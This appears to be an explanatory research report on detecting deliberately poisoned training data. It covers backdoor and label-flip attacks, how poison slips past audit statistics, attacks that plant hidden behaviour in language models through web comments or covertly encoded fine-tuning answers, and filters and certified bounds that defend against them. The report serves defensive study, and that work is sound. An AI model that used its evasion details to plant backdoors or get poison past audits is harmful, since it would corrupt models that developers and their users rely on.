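# Auditing training data for planted poison when the attacker adapts

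## What data poisoning is and what an audit can see

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Training adjusts the model's many internal values, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. For an image classifier, an example is a picture with a label, such as "truck". For a language model, it is a passage of text, and the model learns to predict how the passage continues. Anyone who can change some of the examples can therefore change the model without touching its code. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms.

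A poisoned example is a training example that someone planted or altered on purpose to change the trained model's behaviour. Web data also contains many wrong labels and other junk that nobody planted, and large models tolerate a surprising amount of it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this tolerance of random noise with deliberate poisoning, where poisoning as little as 0.001% of a dataset has been enough for some attacks. To look for poisoned examples, a defender needs an audit rule, which is a procedure for deciding which training examples to inspect, flag or remove.

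### Three aims

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, sort poisoning attacks by what the attacker wants.

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make the model worse at everything. In a 2008 attack on spam filters that NIST describes, the attacker sends spam containing long runs of words common in legitimate mail. The filter trains on these messages as spam, begins to block legitimate mail, and becomes useless. This damage is hard to hide because it shows up in ordinary accuracy figures.

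An attacker may instead want an error on one chosen input, such as a malware scanner passing one particular file. The attacker could add several close variants of that file to the training data with the label "harmless". The scanner would then misclassify that file but still classify nearly everything else correctly, so an accuracy test over thousands of other files would not reveal the change.

The remaining aim is a backdoor, behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In the standard example, BadNets (2017), the attacker added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier worked normally on ordinary images but assigned the chosen class to any image with the patch. This attacker needs access to both the training data and the finished model's inputs, because someone has to put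 the trigger in those inputs.

Attacks on language models don't always fit these categories neatly. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, and then measured which one the trained model favoured. This attack has no trigger and doesn't need to reduce the model's general accuracy. It is closest to a targeted attack, but its target is a topic rather than a single input.

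### Who can plant an example

Web publishers are the most obvious source. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures later. Some of the domains expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one decides what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets, and $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the widely used LAION-400M. They also found that the official Wikipedia snapshot copies articles in a predictable order, so a vandal can edit an article just before it is copied. Moderators usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the bad version.

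An attacker also doesn't have to own a page. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that a stranger posts in a comment section would reach training data. They detected comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far passed the quality filters of a modern training pipeline. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the same corpus. Graf and colleagues take from earlier work the figure that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor. If that is right, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. The estimate comes from a simulation on archived pages and treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, so live moderation would increase the number of pages needed.

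Labellers have narrower access because they control the label on a picture but not the picture itself. They may be crowd workers or a "teacher" model that produces labels automatically. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, study a backdoor that an attacker installs by changing only labels.

Suppliers who sell or share datasets and pretrained models can also be a source of poison. In May 2025, IC3, the FBI's internet-crime centre, published guidance that treats the data supply chain as a separate risk area. A company that outsources all of its training is even more exposed, because an audit of the data it sent cannot show what the outside firm did afterwards.

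Insiders are the hardest group to document. In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had fired an employee for interfering with the training of its models. The social-media posts that Fortune (2024) cites describe an intern who injected code and altered parameters. The case is evidence that insiders have the access needed to poison data, but not that any of them has done so.

Few poisoning attacks by outsiders have been confirmed. NIST lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016, mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples that someone submitted to the malware service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from data the public sent them. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Most of what we know about poisoners therefore comes from researchers simulating attacks.

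### An audit as three choices

Dey and Islam divide an audit into three parts that a defender can choose separately: a feature space, a statistic and a removal rule.

The feature space is the numerical representation in which the auditor measures distance or similarity between examples. Raw pixels are a poor guide to whether two pictures show the same thing, so the auditor converts each example into a list of numbers, with similar examples getting similar lists. The numbers might be word counts, the internal activations of a model trained on the suspect data, or the output of a separate encoder trained without the suspect labels.

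The statistic turns each example's position into a suspicion score. One simple choice is the distance between an example and the average of its class. Another is the share of the example's *k* nearest neighbours whose labels differ from its own. If *k* is 20 and 14 of the pictures nearest to a picture labelled "deer" have other labels, the score is 0.7.

The removal rule determines which examples to delete based on their scores. It might delete everything that scores above 0.5, the 3,000 highest-scoring examples, or the top 5% of each class. The choice of rule can greatly change how much poison is removed. Dey and Islam used a published method called SPECTRE to delete 2,728 examples. It caught 23% of the poison when they deleted the highest scores overall, and 80.5% when they made the same number of deletions within the class that held nearly all the poison.

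Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write the procedure down formally. Call the clean data D_c, the poison D_p, and their union D. The defender

1. computes summary values β from D, for instance the average position of each class;
2. gives every example x with label y a score s_β(x, y);
3. keeps the example only if the score is below a threshold τ_y, set so that a fixed fraction of each class goes;
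4. trains the model on what remains.

In step 1, the defender cannot compute β from D_c because they don't know which examples are clean. The poison therefore affects the standard used to detect it. An attacker who plants enough poison, or places it well, can shift the class averages or give an odd-looking example equally odd neighbours.

### Counting what an audit catches

In one of Dey and Islam's experiments, the training set holds 50,000 small images. An attacker has changed the labels of 1,500 of them so that the trained model will classify a truck as a deer whenever a faint wave pattern covers the image. The audit removes 1,419 images.

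| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Clean | 69 | 48,431 | 48,500 |
| Total | 1,419 | 48,581 | 50,000 |

Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the audit flags, here 1,350 out of 1,500, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, here 69 out of 48,500, or 0.14%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 1,350 out of 1,419, or 95%. Dey and Islam chose the cut-off that yields 90% recall, which a real defender could not do without knowing which labels were false.

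The attack success rate, which is not in the table, is how often the trained model does what the attacker wanted on the inputs the attacker cares about. Measuring it requires training the model and testing it. Dey and Islam put the wave pattern on 1,000 test pictures of trucks. Without an audit, the model classified 99.7% of them as deer. After a somewhat larger removal of 2,981 images, it classified 0.2% of them as deer. A model trained on entirely clean labels makes some of the same mistakes, so zero is not always the right baseline. The clean-label rate was 0.1% for trucks and deer, but 6.1% in a parallel experiment with dogs and cats.

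Recall and false-positive rate depend on where the defender sets the threshold, so researchers often report a single figure that covers every threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises what share of the flagged examples is poisoned as the defender lowers the threshold to catch more of the poison. A perfect ranking also scores 1 on this measure, but a random ranking scores about the share of poison in the data, which is 3% in this case.

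AUROC and AUPRC can make the same audit look very different. On the truck images, the neighbour-disagreement score has an AUROC of 0.986 and an AUPRC of 0.614. Nearly all clean images rank below nearly all poisoned ones, but 1% of the 48,500 clean images is 485 images, enough to crowd the top of the list, where the deletions happen.

### What the attacker may know

Standard classifications of attacker knowledge mostly concern the model. Cinà and colleagues classify attackers by whether they know the training data, the model and the test data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) similarly grades attackers from those who know everything to those who have only the training data. Once a defender runs an audit, a classification needs to distinguish four other things.

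Koh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all the clean data, reasoning that a defence should hold up against a well-informed opponent. This assumption is partly realistic for web text, since the big crawls are public.

An attacker may know the feature space, statistic and threshold that an audit uses. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run publicly released filtering tools on their own drafts.

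If the rule involves chance, an attacker may or may not know how the random draws came out. Carlini and colleagues propose capturing articles in random order for Wikipedia snapshots. The defender can announce this policy, and it still works as long as nobody can predict when a given article will be captured.

Finally, an attacker may be able to submit trial examples and see the auditor's verdicts. Dey and Islam assume an attacker that knows the auditor's rule and can also look up the suspicion score of any label change before making it. Verdicts are most useful to an attacker who doesn't know the rule, because enough of them will show roughly what it is. An attacker who already has both the rule and the data can compute the verdicts without submitting anything.

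An attacker can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another, which the word "adaptive" obscures. In computer security, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it, so the term refers to knowledge of the defence's rule. Security researchers rightly regard such attacks as the proper test of a defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests. Those defences guarded against doctored inputs to a finished model, not against poisoned training data, but inadequate testing is common there too. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58%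 considered an adaptive attacker.

In statistics, *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) calls an adversary adaptive if it sees the actual sample before choosing what to corrupt, and oblivious if it can only corrupt the distribution from which the sample will be drawn. If the adversary can corrupt 3% of the data and the sample has 50,000 examples, an adaptive adversary looks at all of them and picks the best 1,500 to replace. An oblivious adversary must choose in advance how to distort the source, and chance then determines which examples are bad. Both may know the defender's algorithm perfectly, because the definitions consider the worst corruption against a given algorithm. An adversary that is oblivious in the statistical sense can therefore be fully adaptive in the security sense.

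Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that an adversary gains only a limited advantage from seeing the sample. Their defender collects a much larger sample and runs the original algorithm on a random part of it, so the adversary cannot tell which examples the algorithm will use. The sample size their proof requires grows with the fourth power of the original. Hiding the data therefore gains the defender little that extra data could not, but the result does not cover whether hiding the rule helps.

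In this report, an "adaptive attacker" knows or anticipates the audit rule and chooses the poison accordingly. A "sample-aware attacker" sees the clean data before choosing the corruption. A "fixed attacker" chooses the poison without regard to the audit rule.

### Five views and four questions

What should a defender do? Five answers have serious support:

- Poison that changes a model leaves a statistical trace, so a good enough test can filter it out before training.
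- A defender need not find the poison at all, because some training methods come with a certificate, a proved upper limit on the damage that any attack within stated bounds can do.
- Attackers respond to audits, so the defender should treat the audit as a game and choose a strategy, possibly a randomised one, that holds up against the best response.
- Real attackers have limited knowledge and particular goals, so the defender should model what they believe and want instead of assuming the worst.
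- The content of an example reveals too little, so the defender should keep provenance, a record of where each example came from and who changed it, and should test the trained model directly.

Four questions divide them:

- Does poison have to look unusual in order to work?
- Does a defender gain anything by keeping the audit rule secret?
- Can an audit find a few hundred poisoned examples in a corpus of billions?
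- Does catching more of the poison make the trained model safer?

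## The case that poison leaves a statistical trace and can be filtered out

The argument for filtering is that an attacker who wants to change what a model learns has to supply examples that differ from the clean data. Training fits a model's parameters to its examples, so an extra example that closely resembles the clean ones moves the parameters roughly where they would have gone anyway. A defender who discards whatever looks too different therefore removes the attacker's influence, without needing to know who the attacker is or what they want. Koh and colleagues set out this reasoning before challenging it, and eCampusOntario's *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, a 2025 textbook chapter, still gives it as the basis for cleaning data before training.

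People who favour filtering argue that poisoned data differs statistically from clean data, but not that the difference will always show in the same place. A picture of a truck labelled "deer" is odd only because the label doesn't match the picture. Other poison looks normal until a neural network has processed it. They can therefore accept that many tests fail, because in their view a test that fails has measured the wrong thing.

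### Two filters from 2008

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who wrote 1% of the training messages, filling junk mail with the vocabulary of legitimate mail, could make the SpamBayes filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, directly measures the harm each message does. The defender draws 20 messages to train on and 50 to test on, trains once with the suspect message and once without it, and compares the errors. After five such draws, the defender rejects the message if its average harm is too high.

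Each attack message made the filter misclassify, on average, at least 6.8 legitimate messages that it would otherwise have classified correctly. The most harmful ordinary spam message caused 4.4 such errors. A threshold between those two numbers caught all the attack messages and none of the 120 ordinary ones. The small training sets help because one message out of 20 can noticeably change a filter, especially if it contains a whole dictionary, while one out of 10,000 usually can't.

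The defence failed against a narrower attack. A contractor who wants to block a rival's bid can send spam containing the words the bid is likely to contain. Nelson and colleagues could detect only damage to mail they already had. The bid hasn't arrived yet, so it isn't among the 50 test messages, and the filter's score on those barely changes.

In the same year, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, cleaned the data that trains network-intrusion sensors. Such a sensor learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the sensor learns that the attack is normal. Cretu and colleagues relied on timing. They expected any given attack to appear in short bursts, so they cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a separate small model on each. These 100 "micro-models" then voted on every packet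 P in a further 100 hours of traffic:

SCORE(P) = (1/W) Σ_i w_i L_i(P)

Here L_i(P) is 1 if micro-model *i* labels the packet abnormal and 0 if not, w_i is that model's weight, and W is the sum of the weights. The defender removes packets that score above a threshold V and trains the real sensor on the rest. With equal weights, this filter removes the attack as long as the share of micro-models that learned it as normal stays below 1 − V.

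One sensor, Anagram, detected none of the attacks on three servers when it trained on the raw traffic. After cleaning, it detected all of them, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.34%. The detection rate of a second sensor, Payl, had ranged from 0% to 64% and rose to between 61% and 87%. Cretu and colleagues then planted one attack packet in every slice, and Anagram's detection rate dropped to between 29% and 38%. Their remedy was for several sites to share their models of abnormal traffic, in the hope that no attacker could saturate all the sites at once.

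### Five classical tests

Most later filters score each example by its position in a feature space. Koh and colleagues give formulas for five standard scores, where x is an example's list of features, y is its label, and μ_y is the average of all examples labelled y, including any poisoned ones.

- Distance to the class centroid: s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖. The centroid is just the class average, and an example far from it in any direction is suspicious.
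- Slab: s(x, y) = |(μ₁ − μ₋₁) · (x − μ_y)|. With two classes, the defender draws a line between the two averages and measures only how far the example lies from its own average along that line. The idea is that poison meant to confuse the two classes has to move along it, while oddities in other directions are mostly noise.
- Training loss: s(x, y) = ℓ(θ̂; x, y). The defender trains a model with parameters θ̂ on all the data and measures its error ℓ on each example. An example that the model fits badly even after training on it probably contradicts the others. For a linear model this resembles the slab score, except that training picks the direction.
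- Distance from a low-rank subspace: s(x, y) = ‖(I − VVᵀ)x‖. Features tend to vary together, as "invoice" and "payment" do in emails, so a few directions can describe most of the variation in clean data. The columns of V are the *k* directions that describe the most, and the score is the length of whatever they leave unexplained.
- Nearest neighbours: s(x, y) is the distance from x to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, with *k* = 5 in their experiments. An isolated example gets a high score.

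Centroid and slab scores depend on averages over a whole class, so a few new examples barely change them. The other three scores are more sensitive to small groups. For instance, five poisoned examples in a tight clump make each other look less isolated.

As written, the subspace and neighbour scores don't use the label, so they can't reveal an attacker who changes nothing else. Dey and Islam therefore score the agreement between image and label. In symbols, their neighbour-disagreement score for example *i*, with label y_i and *k* nearest neighbours N(i), is

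d(i) = (1/k) Σ_{j ∈ N(i)} 1[y_j ≠ y_i]

The term in brackets counts 1 for each neighbour that disagrees. Their prototype score compares the image's features f_i with the average of every class c:

p(i) = max_c (f_i · μ_c) − f_i · μ_{y_i}

The dot product is larger when two lists of numbers are more alike, so p(i) measures how much better some other class would suit the image. In two of the experiments, p(i) was exactly zero for about 92% of the images, because the assigned class was already the best match. The neighbour score is coarser, since with *k* = 20 it can take only 21 values. In the experiment with trucks and deer, 396 images tied for the highest score, so a defender who could delete fewer than that would be choosing among them by their order in the file.

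A defender can also correct a suspicious label instead of deleting the example. eCampusOntario describes a 2018 method by Paudice and colleagues that changes an example's label to match its neighbours' when a large enough share of them have the same label.

### A centroid that the poison has moved

All these scores depend on data that may contain poison, which can distort them. Suppose a class has nine clean one-dimensional examples, at the whole numbers from 1 to 9, and an attacker plants three more at 12. The mean of the clean examples is 5. The planted examples are 7 away from that mean and no clean example is more than 4 away, so any sensible threshold on distance from the clean mean would separate them.

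The defender can't compute that mean, only the mean of all twelve examples, which is 6.75.

| Centre used | Its position | Distance to the clean example at 1 | Distance to the planted examples at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the clean examples | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Mean of all twelve | 6.75 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Mean after trimming three | 6.22 | 5.22 | 5.78 |

Now the most suspicious example is the clean one at 1. Deleting it moves the mean further towards the poison, which makes the clean example at 2 the most suspicious. A defender who kept repeating this step would delete all nine clean examples before any planted one.

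If a share ε of the class is poison at a distance g from the clean mean, the poison moves the mean by εg. The planted examples stay further out than every clean one only if g > r/(1 − 2ε), where r is the distance from the clean mean to the furthest clean example. In this case ε is 25% and r is 4, so the attacker is safe up to a distance of 8. If ε were 3%, that limit would fall to about 4.3 and the defender would easily catch the same three examples. Koh and colleagues, whose attacker adds at most 3% poison, note that a small share can't move a centroid very far if the clean data is well clustered. One extreme example could move it far, but the filter would remove that example.

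However, ε here is a share of the class, which can be much larger than the share of the dataset. In one of Dey and Islam's experiments, the attacker changed 3% of all labels. Of the changed images, 1,209 were relabeled "deer", so about a fifth of the images with that label were mislabeled.

The defender can limit the problem by trimming, which means computing a provisional mean, setting aside the examples furthest from it, and computing the mean again. In the example above, the three furthest from 6.75 are the clean example at 1 and two of the planted ones. The mean of the remaining nine is 6.22, and measured from that mean, the planted examples are again the most suspicious. Setting aside only two isn't enough, because the new mean is then 6.8, so the defender needs some idea of how much poison there is. Dey and Islam trim 20% of each class in one version of their prototype score, and they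 didn't try other values.

### Looking inside a trained network

A backdoor does no damage until its trigger appears, and the defender has no test data containing the trigger. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that the defender therefore can't find the backdoor by testing for lost accuracy. They instead looked at a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer. Suppose an attacker puts stickers on pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The trained network gives the same answer for these pictures as for real speed-limit signs, but it does so by recognising a stop sign and a sticker, so the activations should differ.

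Activation clustering first trains a network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. It then reduces each example's activations to ten numbers and splits each class into two clusters with *k*-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the average of its points. The algorithm returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether either one is poison.

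Chen and colleagues compare three ways to decide whether a class contains poison. Checking cluster size needs the least computation. Clean classes split roughly in half, or 70/30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. The silhouette score measures how cleanly the two clusters separate. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15 and no clean class scored above 0.11, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. The most reliable way was to retrain without the suspect cluster and let the new model classify it. The new model mostly gives clean examples the labels they already had and poisoned examples the label of the class they came from. For example, it classifies most stop signs with stickers as stop signs.

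When 10% of each class in a set of handwritten digits was poisoned, clustering the network's activations correctly sorted 99.97% of images into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels got 58.6% right, which is worse than calling every image clean. Activation clustering also worked on movie reviews, where the attacker had added a made-up word to positive reviews and labelled them negative. A list of common words from the smaller cluster included "good" and "fun", which a person could recognize as odd for negative reviews. To test whether the algorithm would split a varied class along its natural lines instead, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and planted 4s, 5s and 6s in it. Accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

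Activation clustering works only if the poisoned examples form their own cluster and make up a noticeable minority of the class. In these experiments, they made up at least about 9% of the class. Subtle triggers may not produce a separate cluster. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a trigger that changes one pixel, for which the features of clean and poisoned images overlap.

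#### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, need no separate clump, only a shift in a common direction. Their filter has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data and record the features R(x) of every example at a late layer.
2. Within each class, subtract the class average R̄ from the features.
3. Find v, the direction in which these centred features vary most. In matrix terms, v is the top singular vector.
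4. Give each example the score τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Delete the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks could be poisoned, and retrain from scratch.

The reason v should point at the poison comes from a short calculation. Let Δ be the gap between the average features of clean and poisoned examples, and let ε be the share of poison in the class. Write Σ_clean and Σ_poison for the covariance matrices of the two groups, which record how much the features vary in every direction. The covariance of the mixture is then

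Σ = (1 − ε) Σ_clean + ε Σ_poison + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ

The last term is variation that exists only because there are two groups, and all of it lies along Δ. Suppose neither group varies by more than σ² in any direction and the gap ‖Δ‖ is 10σ. With 5% poison, the last term adds 4.75σ² along Δ, far more than any other source of variation, so v points almost exactly along Δ. With 0.5% poison it adds only about 0.5σ², and ordinary variation may hide it. Tran and colleagues prove that their score separates the groups whenever ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε. This guarantee requires a gap of about 11σ at 5% poison and about 35σ at 0.5%. The constant 6 is loose, and the filter often works with smaller gaps.

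The theorem is of little use when the gap is small, as it is in raw pixels, where Tran and colleagues found the signal too weak for the filter. Their explanation for why the filter works better on a network's features is the best argument that backdoors in particular leave a trace. A trigger predicts the attacker's label almost perfectly, so training strongly pushes the network to amplify it. A more effective backdoor should therefore make the poisoned examples stand out more. To avoid this, an attacker would need a trigger that the network learns without amplifying.

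The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to one class. Adding poisoned car images to the cat class raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second-largest only from 892 to 1,031. One round of filtering often removed every poisoned image. In the worst case with the main network, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a model trained on clean data.

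Researchers still use the score. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies a version of it to models that many parties train together. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies it on models of computer code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

The filter depends on the gap, though. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images whose features lay close to those of the class they were planted in. Each test used a class of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the filter could flag 135. It found none of the poisoned images in most tests and about half of them in one, even though the experimenters had limited the search to the poisoned class.

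#### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the spectral filter also fails against ordinary backdoors when there is less poison. With 125 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the attack succeeded 63% of the time without a defence and 83% of the time after filtering, because the filter had deleted clean images.

But clean images also vary, and v points in whichever direction has the most variance. Suppose clean features have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in a second, and poison makes up 2.5% of the class and sits 6 units away in the second direction. By the formula above, the poison raises the variance in the second direction from 1 to about 1.9, but v still points in the first direction, where the poison looks normal.

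The solution is to rescale, or "whiten", the features so that clean data varies equally in every direction. Dividing by the clean variances leaves a variance of 1 in the first direction and 1.9 in the second, so v now points at the poison. But as with the centroid, the defender has only the contaminated data, and dividing by the contaminated variances gives 1 in both directions, which erases the signal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes the same point for many dimensions, where v points at the poison only by chance after whitening with contaminated data.

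Hayase and colleagues therefore estimate the clean mean and covariance with methods from robust statistics, which stay accurate when someone has corrupted a limited share of the data. They whiten with those estimates and then score each example. Their score comes from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), which addresses another weakness of using v alone, namely that different outliers may lie in different directions. For a whitened example h, the score is

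τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened data, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal. Clean data alone would have covariance I, with variance 1 in every direction, so Σ̃ − I is the excess variance. Q gives more weight to directions with more excess variance. At α = 0 all directions count equally, and as α grows, the score approaches the squared projection on v alone. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4.

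The robust estimate greatly improved detection in one test, where the attacker spread three different one-pixel triggers over 250 poisoned images. The new score found none of these images without whitening, 119 with ordinary whitening and 245 with robust whitening. In all the reported experiments with pixel and wave-pattern triggers, the attack success rate after retraining was at most 0.4%. The filter also removed every poisoned image in a set of attacks that use correctly labelled pictures. One of these attacks used only 62 poisoned images, and the older spectral filter found none of them.

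This is good evidence that when tests miss poison, they are measuring the wrong thing. With the same poison and the same network, a better statistic revealed a trace that the earlier one had missed.

SPECTRE requires more from the defender, however, including an estimate of the share of poison. The theory behind its robust estimates assumes that clean features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. It also needs far more examples than features. Each class had 5,000 clean images, and each image had 4,096 features, so Hayase and colleagues first had to compress the features to a smaller number. No single number worked for every attack, so they tried many and kept whichever gave the highest average score after a trial cleaning.

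#### When the network's own features hide the poison

The filters above all rely on a network trained on the suspect data. Dey and Islam found that this can be a poor choice when the attack changes only labels. They tested their neighbour-disagreement score on an attack meant to get dogs classified as cats, varying only the feature space. With features from the poisoned network, the AUROC was 0.546, hardly better than chance. With features from DINOv2, a public image encoder not trained on the labels, it was 0.967. Features from the same kind of network trained on the correct labels gave 0.995, so the false labels caused the low AUROC, not the kind of network.

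This is consistent with Tran and colleagues, who needed the trained network to make the poison visible, because they studied a different kind of poison. Their attacker put a trigger in the training images, and the network learned to amplify it. An attacker who changes only labels leaves nothing in the image to amplify. The only clue is that the image and label don't match, and that mismatch gradually disappears as the network learns to fit the false label. A defender who doesn't know which kind of poison to expect has reason to run both checks.

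Few of these filters were tested against poison designed to evade them. Chen and colleagues argued that evasion would be difficult because the attacker doesn't control how the defender trains the network, but they left the question to further work. Hayase and colleagues used triggers split into several parts, which weaken the signal that the older spectral filter needs, but their main experiments include no attack designed against robust whitening. Dey and Islam tested an attacker who knew the audit. Their prototype score had performed best against a fixed attacker but was the first that the adaptive attacker evaded. That attacker could choose which images to relabel but not their new labels, so an attacker who could choose both might do better still.

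### Filters for text

Text can also be filtered by counting words or by having a language model read it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested several such filters on the prompts and answers that companies use to fine-tune language models.

The simplest filter compares word frequencies. For each word, it divides the count in the suspect dataset by the count in a reference dataset, treating a reference count of zero as one. It flags examples that contain words with unusually high ratios. This should catch a trigger phrase an attacker has repeated in hundreds of examples, since normal text hardly ever contains it. The filter needs a reference dataset that resembles the clean part of the data, and it can't catch poison made of common words in normal proportions.

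A filter can also use a language model as a judge. In the basic version, the judge reads 1,000 examples, lists suspicious themes, and removes every example that matches one. In a stronger version, the experimenters tell the judge how the attack works and what it is for, which a real defender could not count on knowing. Both versions work only if the poison is recognisable from what the text says.

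A defender can try to remove poison without finding it by having another model paraphrase every answer in the dataset. The defender hopes that the poison depends on exact wording and won't survive, but has to accept that the model also rewords all the clean answers.

On known attacks, the first two filters both caught every example containing a planted trigger word. In a dataset about Israeli dishes designed to change a model's behaviour more broadly, the word filter caught nothing, but the fully informed judge caught everything. Draganov and colleagues also rebuilt two attacks that hide a code in innocent-looking answers. A judge given the code removed all the encoded examples and none of the 1,035 ordinary ones mixed in with each attack.

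The same filters caught at most 5.8% of the examples in an attack that Draganov and colleagues had built to leave no overt sign, which is about the rate at which they flagged clean text. Paraphrasing didn't reliably stop the attack either. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE also failed, but the test was hardly fair to these three methods. They look for a minority that differs from a clean majority, so they can't work on datasets that are entirely poisoned, as these generally were. The features also came from a general-purpose sentence encoder and not from the model trained on the poison, where the signal should be strongest if Tran and colleagues are right. These problems don't explain why the word filter and the judge failed, because both compared the text with an outside standard.

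Another result suggests that the poison did leave a trace. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled samples of the poison and used it to sort examples into five groups, one clean and four that each favoured a different subject. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Deleting every example it didn't label clean stopped the attack promoting Stalin, but the attacks promoting Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom still worked, with success rates between 34% and 56%.

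## The case for bounding the damage without finding the poison

A defender whose filter misses some of the poison still wants to know how much harm the missed examples can do. Testing the filter against known attacks can't show this, because the next attacker may try something new. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) therefore calculates a single limit on the damage that covers every attack of a given size. On this view, the most useful result of an audit is a limit such as "nobody who adds 3% to this dataset can push the error rate above 10%", even though the defender may never learn which examples are poison, or whether any are.

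### A limit on the average error

The attacker in the 2017 work sees *n* clean examples, knows the defender's method, and adds εn examples. In this report's terms, the attacker is both adaptive and sample-aware. The defender discards everything outside a feasible set F, the set of examples the filter would let through, and trains a linear classifier on the rest. In the experiments, F contained the examples that passed both the centroid test and the slab test.

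The classifier's parameters θ minimise the hinge loss, ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y(θ · x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. This loss is zero for an example well on the correct side of the boundary and at least 1 for any example the classifier gets wrong. The average loss is therefore never smaller than the error rate, so an upper bound on the average loss is also an upper bound on the error rate.

The derivation starts from the loss on future data, which nobody can compute, and replaces it in three steps:

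1. Use the average loss on the clean training examples instead. The two are close if the dataset is large and the training method penalises extreme parameters.
2. Add the loss on whatever poison got past the filter. Losses are never negative, so the total can only rise.
3. Assume that the filter's mistakes on clean data hardly matter, so that the defender in effect trains on all the clean data D_c plus the surviving poison D_p.

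After step 3, the defender's θ is the one that minimises the total from step 2. If L is the sum of the losses, the most damage an attacker can do is approximately

M = max_{D_p ⊆ F} min_θ (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

This is hard to compute, because the attacker has to choose all εn examples together while anticipating how the defender will fit them. Steinhardt and colleagues swap the order, so that the defender fixes θ first and the attacker responds. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the swap can only raise the value:

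M ≤ min_θ U(θ), where U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε max_{(x,y) ∈ F} ℓ(θ; x, y)

Fixing θ makes the problem much easier, because the attacker's best plan is then to plant εn copies of the single feasible example with the highest loss. Suppose some θ has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any feasible example. With 30% poison, U(θ) is at most 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09, so no attack can cause an error rate much above 9%. Every θ gives a valid upper limit on M, and the defender looks for the θ that gives the lowest one.

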